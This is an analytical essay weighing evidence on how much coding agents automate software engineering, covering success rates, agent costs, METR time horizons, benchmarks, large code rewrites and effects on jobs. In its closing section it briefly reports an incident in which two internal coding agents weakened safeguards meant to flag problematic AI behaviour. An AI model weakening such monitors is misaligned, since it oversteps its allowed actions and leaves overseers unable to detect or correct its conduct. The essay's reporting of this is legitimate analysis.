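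The increase since March is also less certain than it looks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. The effect could be large. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of clearly specified tasks and 10% of vague ones (both numbers are invented). If researchers learn to assign clearer tasks, and the share of clear ones rises from a quarter to three quarters, the agent's overall success rate rises from 22.5% to 47.5% without any improvement in the agent. This is almost exactly the rise OpenAI reported.

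The figures could also understate how much the agents improved. In September OpenAI said that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often, so the tasks within each time band may have become harder.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users. Udinmwen's headline for *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) described the lower result as stumbling on "core software engineering". The 25% figure matters more here because writing that code is much closer to an engineer's job. But OpenAI's serving code has to work at enormous scale, and an agent would probably do better on an ordinary business application.

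These figures leave out tasks that an agent completed with some help. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. Many of those would count as successes under the task reading, so OpenAI's data support that reading more strongly than 46% and 35% suggest. Human engineers ask colleagues for help too, so even the whole-job reading should not require agents to complete 100% of tasks without help.

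A more serious limitation is that OpenAI measured only work that people chose to delegate. An agent could succeed at every delegated task and still do a small part of the job. Anthropic's estimate comes closer to measuring the whole job. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic found that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. These shares are weighted by the time people would need to do the work. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Claude itself provided some of the ratings.

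Google DeepMind counted code changes instead, and reported in October that a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of them, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). That leaves about 12% for agents working alone, but the person's part in the other 88% may range from typing one correction to rewriting half the code.

Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given a much higher number. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026), he said in early April that in December 2025 models had gone from handling about 20% of typical engineering tasks to about 80%. OpenAI's estimate for March was 23% on two-to-four-hour tasks. Brockman may have been thinking of shorter tasks, or of tasks that an agent can do with an engineer's help, but his figure cannot describe unaided work on tasks that long.

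### What the agents cost

OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at its list prices, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000 a day. Over 21 working days, the median figure comes to about $50,000 a month, five times the $10,000 a month that the press had reported for a software agent in 2025.

The comparison is misleading because researchers run several agents at once. The Rundown AI reported that agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. Dividing the median of $2,400 by 5.7 gives about $420 for a day's work by one agent, or roughly $8,800 a month, which is close to the old price. This estimate is crude because it divides a median by an average. Heavy users pull average spending well above the median, so the true cost per agent is probably higher.

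Friar's example in September 2026 was an engineer on $250,000 a year, or about $21,000 a month. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use costs more than twice that. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models. Still, it gives its staff very large amounts of agent time, at a cost that would be hard to justify if the people directing the agents added little.

### Longer tasks and code fit to merge

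Coding agents look more impressive on METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is again measured by how long skilled people need. A horizon of 27 hours therefore does not mean that the model works for 27 hours or could safely be left alone for that long.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the month of Friar's talk, the best time horizon was about an hour. METR now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, roughly half the seven months found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* over the previous six years.

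Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, longer than the "couple of days" in Altman's description of OpenAI's future agent. But a model fails half the tasks of that length. If the ratio METR found in 2025 still holds, the best models reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about five to seven hours.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether an agent's code is good enough for a project to accept. More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote the tasks, using repositories they maintain, and each spent over 40 hours per task. They also wrote the marking criteria. An agent that fails a "blocking" criterion, such as a serious error in how the code behaves, gets zero for the task. Otherwise it earns points for meeting the remaining criteria.

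Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. These are average marks, not the share of changes that were fit to merge. For example, a model would score 45.5% if it passed every blocking criterion on half the tasks, earned 91% of the marks on those, and got zero on the rest.

Cognition sells Devin, so it has an interest in how people judge its rivals, but it reported a score of only 23.9% for its own model, SWE-2. The test also came out in October, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

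The standard is strict. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks kept finding subtle faults in the merged changes. Human contributors would probably lose marks too, so the 45.5% figure does not show that agents write worse code than engineers.

Both results can be true because the two tests use different kinds of tasks. METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with a definite target and checkable answers. Cognition contrasts FrontierCode with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, in which the agent must write a faster version of a tool for analysing networks. The instructions for that task list the features the agent can ignore and give the required speed, 5,000 times that of the original. FrontierCode's instructions are less complete. They might mention a bug in one part of the program when the same bug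 exists in a neighbouring part, where a good engineer would look without being asked.

The way companies train models helps to explain the gap. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training favours the attempts that succeed. This works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated in programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy, and cautioned that progress in other work may not have sped up as much. METR's update is consistent with this. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

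The gap between benchmarks and daily work may be very wide. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length expected from METR's results. The expected length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are unreliable because both sides of the comparison are estimates, and Naam projected the METR figures from the models' scores on other benchmarks. Still, a gap of that size would be hard to explain by measurement error alone.

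### Two very large rewrites

Some engineers have nevertheless used agents for projects far longer than 27 hours. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of Bun, the tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner was the only engineer supervising the work.

GitHub used agents to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reported that the project produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, with an AI bill of about $120,000. One engineer, supported by a team, drove most of the work and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

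Sumner's project covered nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than anyone could read closely. Supervision therefore probably meant dividing up the work, deciding what counted as correct, and stepping in when the agents went wrong.

Agents are unusually well suited to rewriting an existing program because the old version already defines what the new one should do, and an engineer can run both and compare the results. The agent does not have to work out what users want or turn a manager's vague idea into a plan. Jon Victor doubted that OpenAI could soon automate that planning step. Even so, these projects show that one engineer can now do some work that used to take a team a year.

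### More code, and somewhat more software

Codex's users increasingly hand over large tasks and supervise several agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex's usage records up to June 2026. Most of the team worked for OpenAI, the others were paid contractors, and Friar was one of four people who reviewed the paper. The team found the number of weekly users had grown more than fivefold since January. In a given week, over 10% of users had at least three agents running at once. The share of individual users who had asked for work that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold.

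The paper describes people among OpenAI's heaviest users who delegate, monitor, review and coordinate several streams of work, which sounds like a team leader's job. OpenAI is an extreme case. Codex produced 99.8% of the output its employees got from Codex and ChatGPT combined, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). In other organisations the share was 63.3%, and only 17.3% of their active users had used Codex in the previous four weeks. Johnston and colleagues argue that such differences depend on how a workplace is organised, since everyone can use much the same models.

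Virtualization Review (2026) pointed out that the paper does not show gains in productivity or quality, because tokens are not finished work. Other evidence suggests that much of the extra activity never reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not keep pace either. Johnston and colleagues, who cite related work by Demirer, attribute this kind of gap to the human work that comes after coding.

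A similar pattern may exist inside OpenAI. In a LessWrong comment, *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) read the charts in OpenAI's November report as showing that changed lines of code per contributor had risen about eightfold, while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, as Grendel1209 says, and a shortage of computing power could also hold experiments back.

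### Whether companies still need engineers

Evidence about jobs is weaker. Technology companies have laid off thousands of engineers over the past two years, and The Next Web noted that managers increasingly give AI as the reason. Friar, however, claims that the number of developers has grown. Neither claim is strong evidence, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and Friar is finance chief of a company that sells to developers. Chen and colleagues, whose study of job advertisements Johnston's team cites, found that demand fell in occupations that AI is likely to automate and rose in those where people work alongside it, and an engineer's job includes plenty of both kinds of work.

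Friar's own hiring has also changed. In June 2026 she said she probably would not hire a finance person who could not use a tool like Codex, and compared it to knowing Excel (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI CFO*). Office workers outside programming made up about a fifth of Codex's users by then. She evidently expects Codex to change what finance departments require of their staff, as spreadsheets did. Her remark was about finance staff, however, so it is little evidence of how many engineers OpenAI needs.

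The best argument that engineering jobs are now largely automated is about teams rather than individuals. If one engineer with agents can do what a team did in a year, most of the jobs on that team have become unnecessary, even though someone still supervises. OpenAI's researchers seem to find the agents that valuable. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. For output to stay the same, the agents would have to make each remaining person about 67% more productive. The question was hypothetical, and respondents did not have to choose which colleagues to lose.

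Agents also now do parts of the job that Friar did not mention in London. Several teams at OpenAI held sessions where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as people asked agents instead, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Anthropic describes Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken data pipeline before asking an engineer whether to deploy the fix. People may not remain the source of ideas for long either. Researchers at OpenAI said Codex had helped produce key insights behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over it.

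But the engineer in the Anthropic example still decides whether the repair goes live. OpenAI says that people set its priorities and choose which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what its agents wrote. In September it announced that it had built an automated research "intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Two months later, OpenAI's staff still complained of "AI slop" and poor judgement.

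Checking also matters for reasons beyond quality. EconoTimes reported that, according to an OpenAI incident report of 20 October, two of the company's internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. A company with nobody checking its agents might not discover such changes.

This second argument is stronger when applied to a single engineer's job. An agent that needs human help on most day-long tasks cannot do the job alone, however quickly it writes code, so the engineer's work has shifted towards choosing tasks, directing agents and judging the results. The first argument may still be right about how many engineering jobs will remain. That depends on how much companies' demand for software grows once it becomes cheaper to write. The 30% rise in releases suggests that so far companies have found it easier to produce code than to turn it into products.
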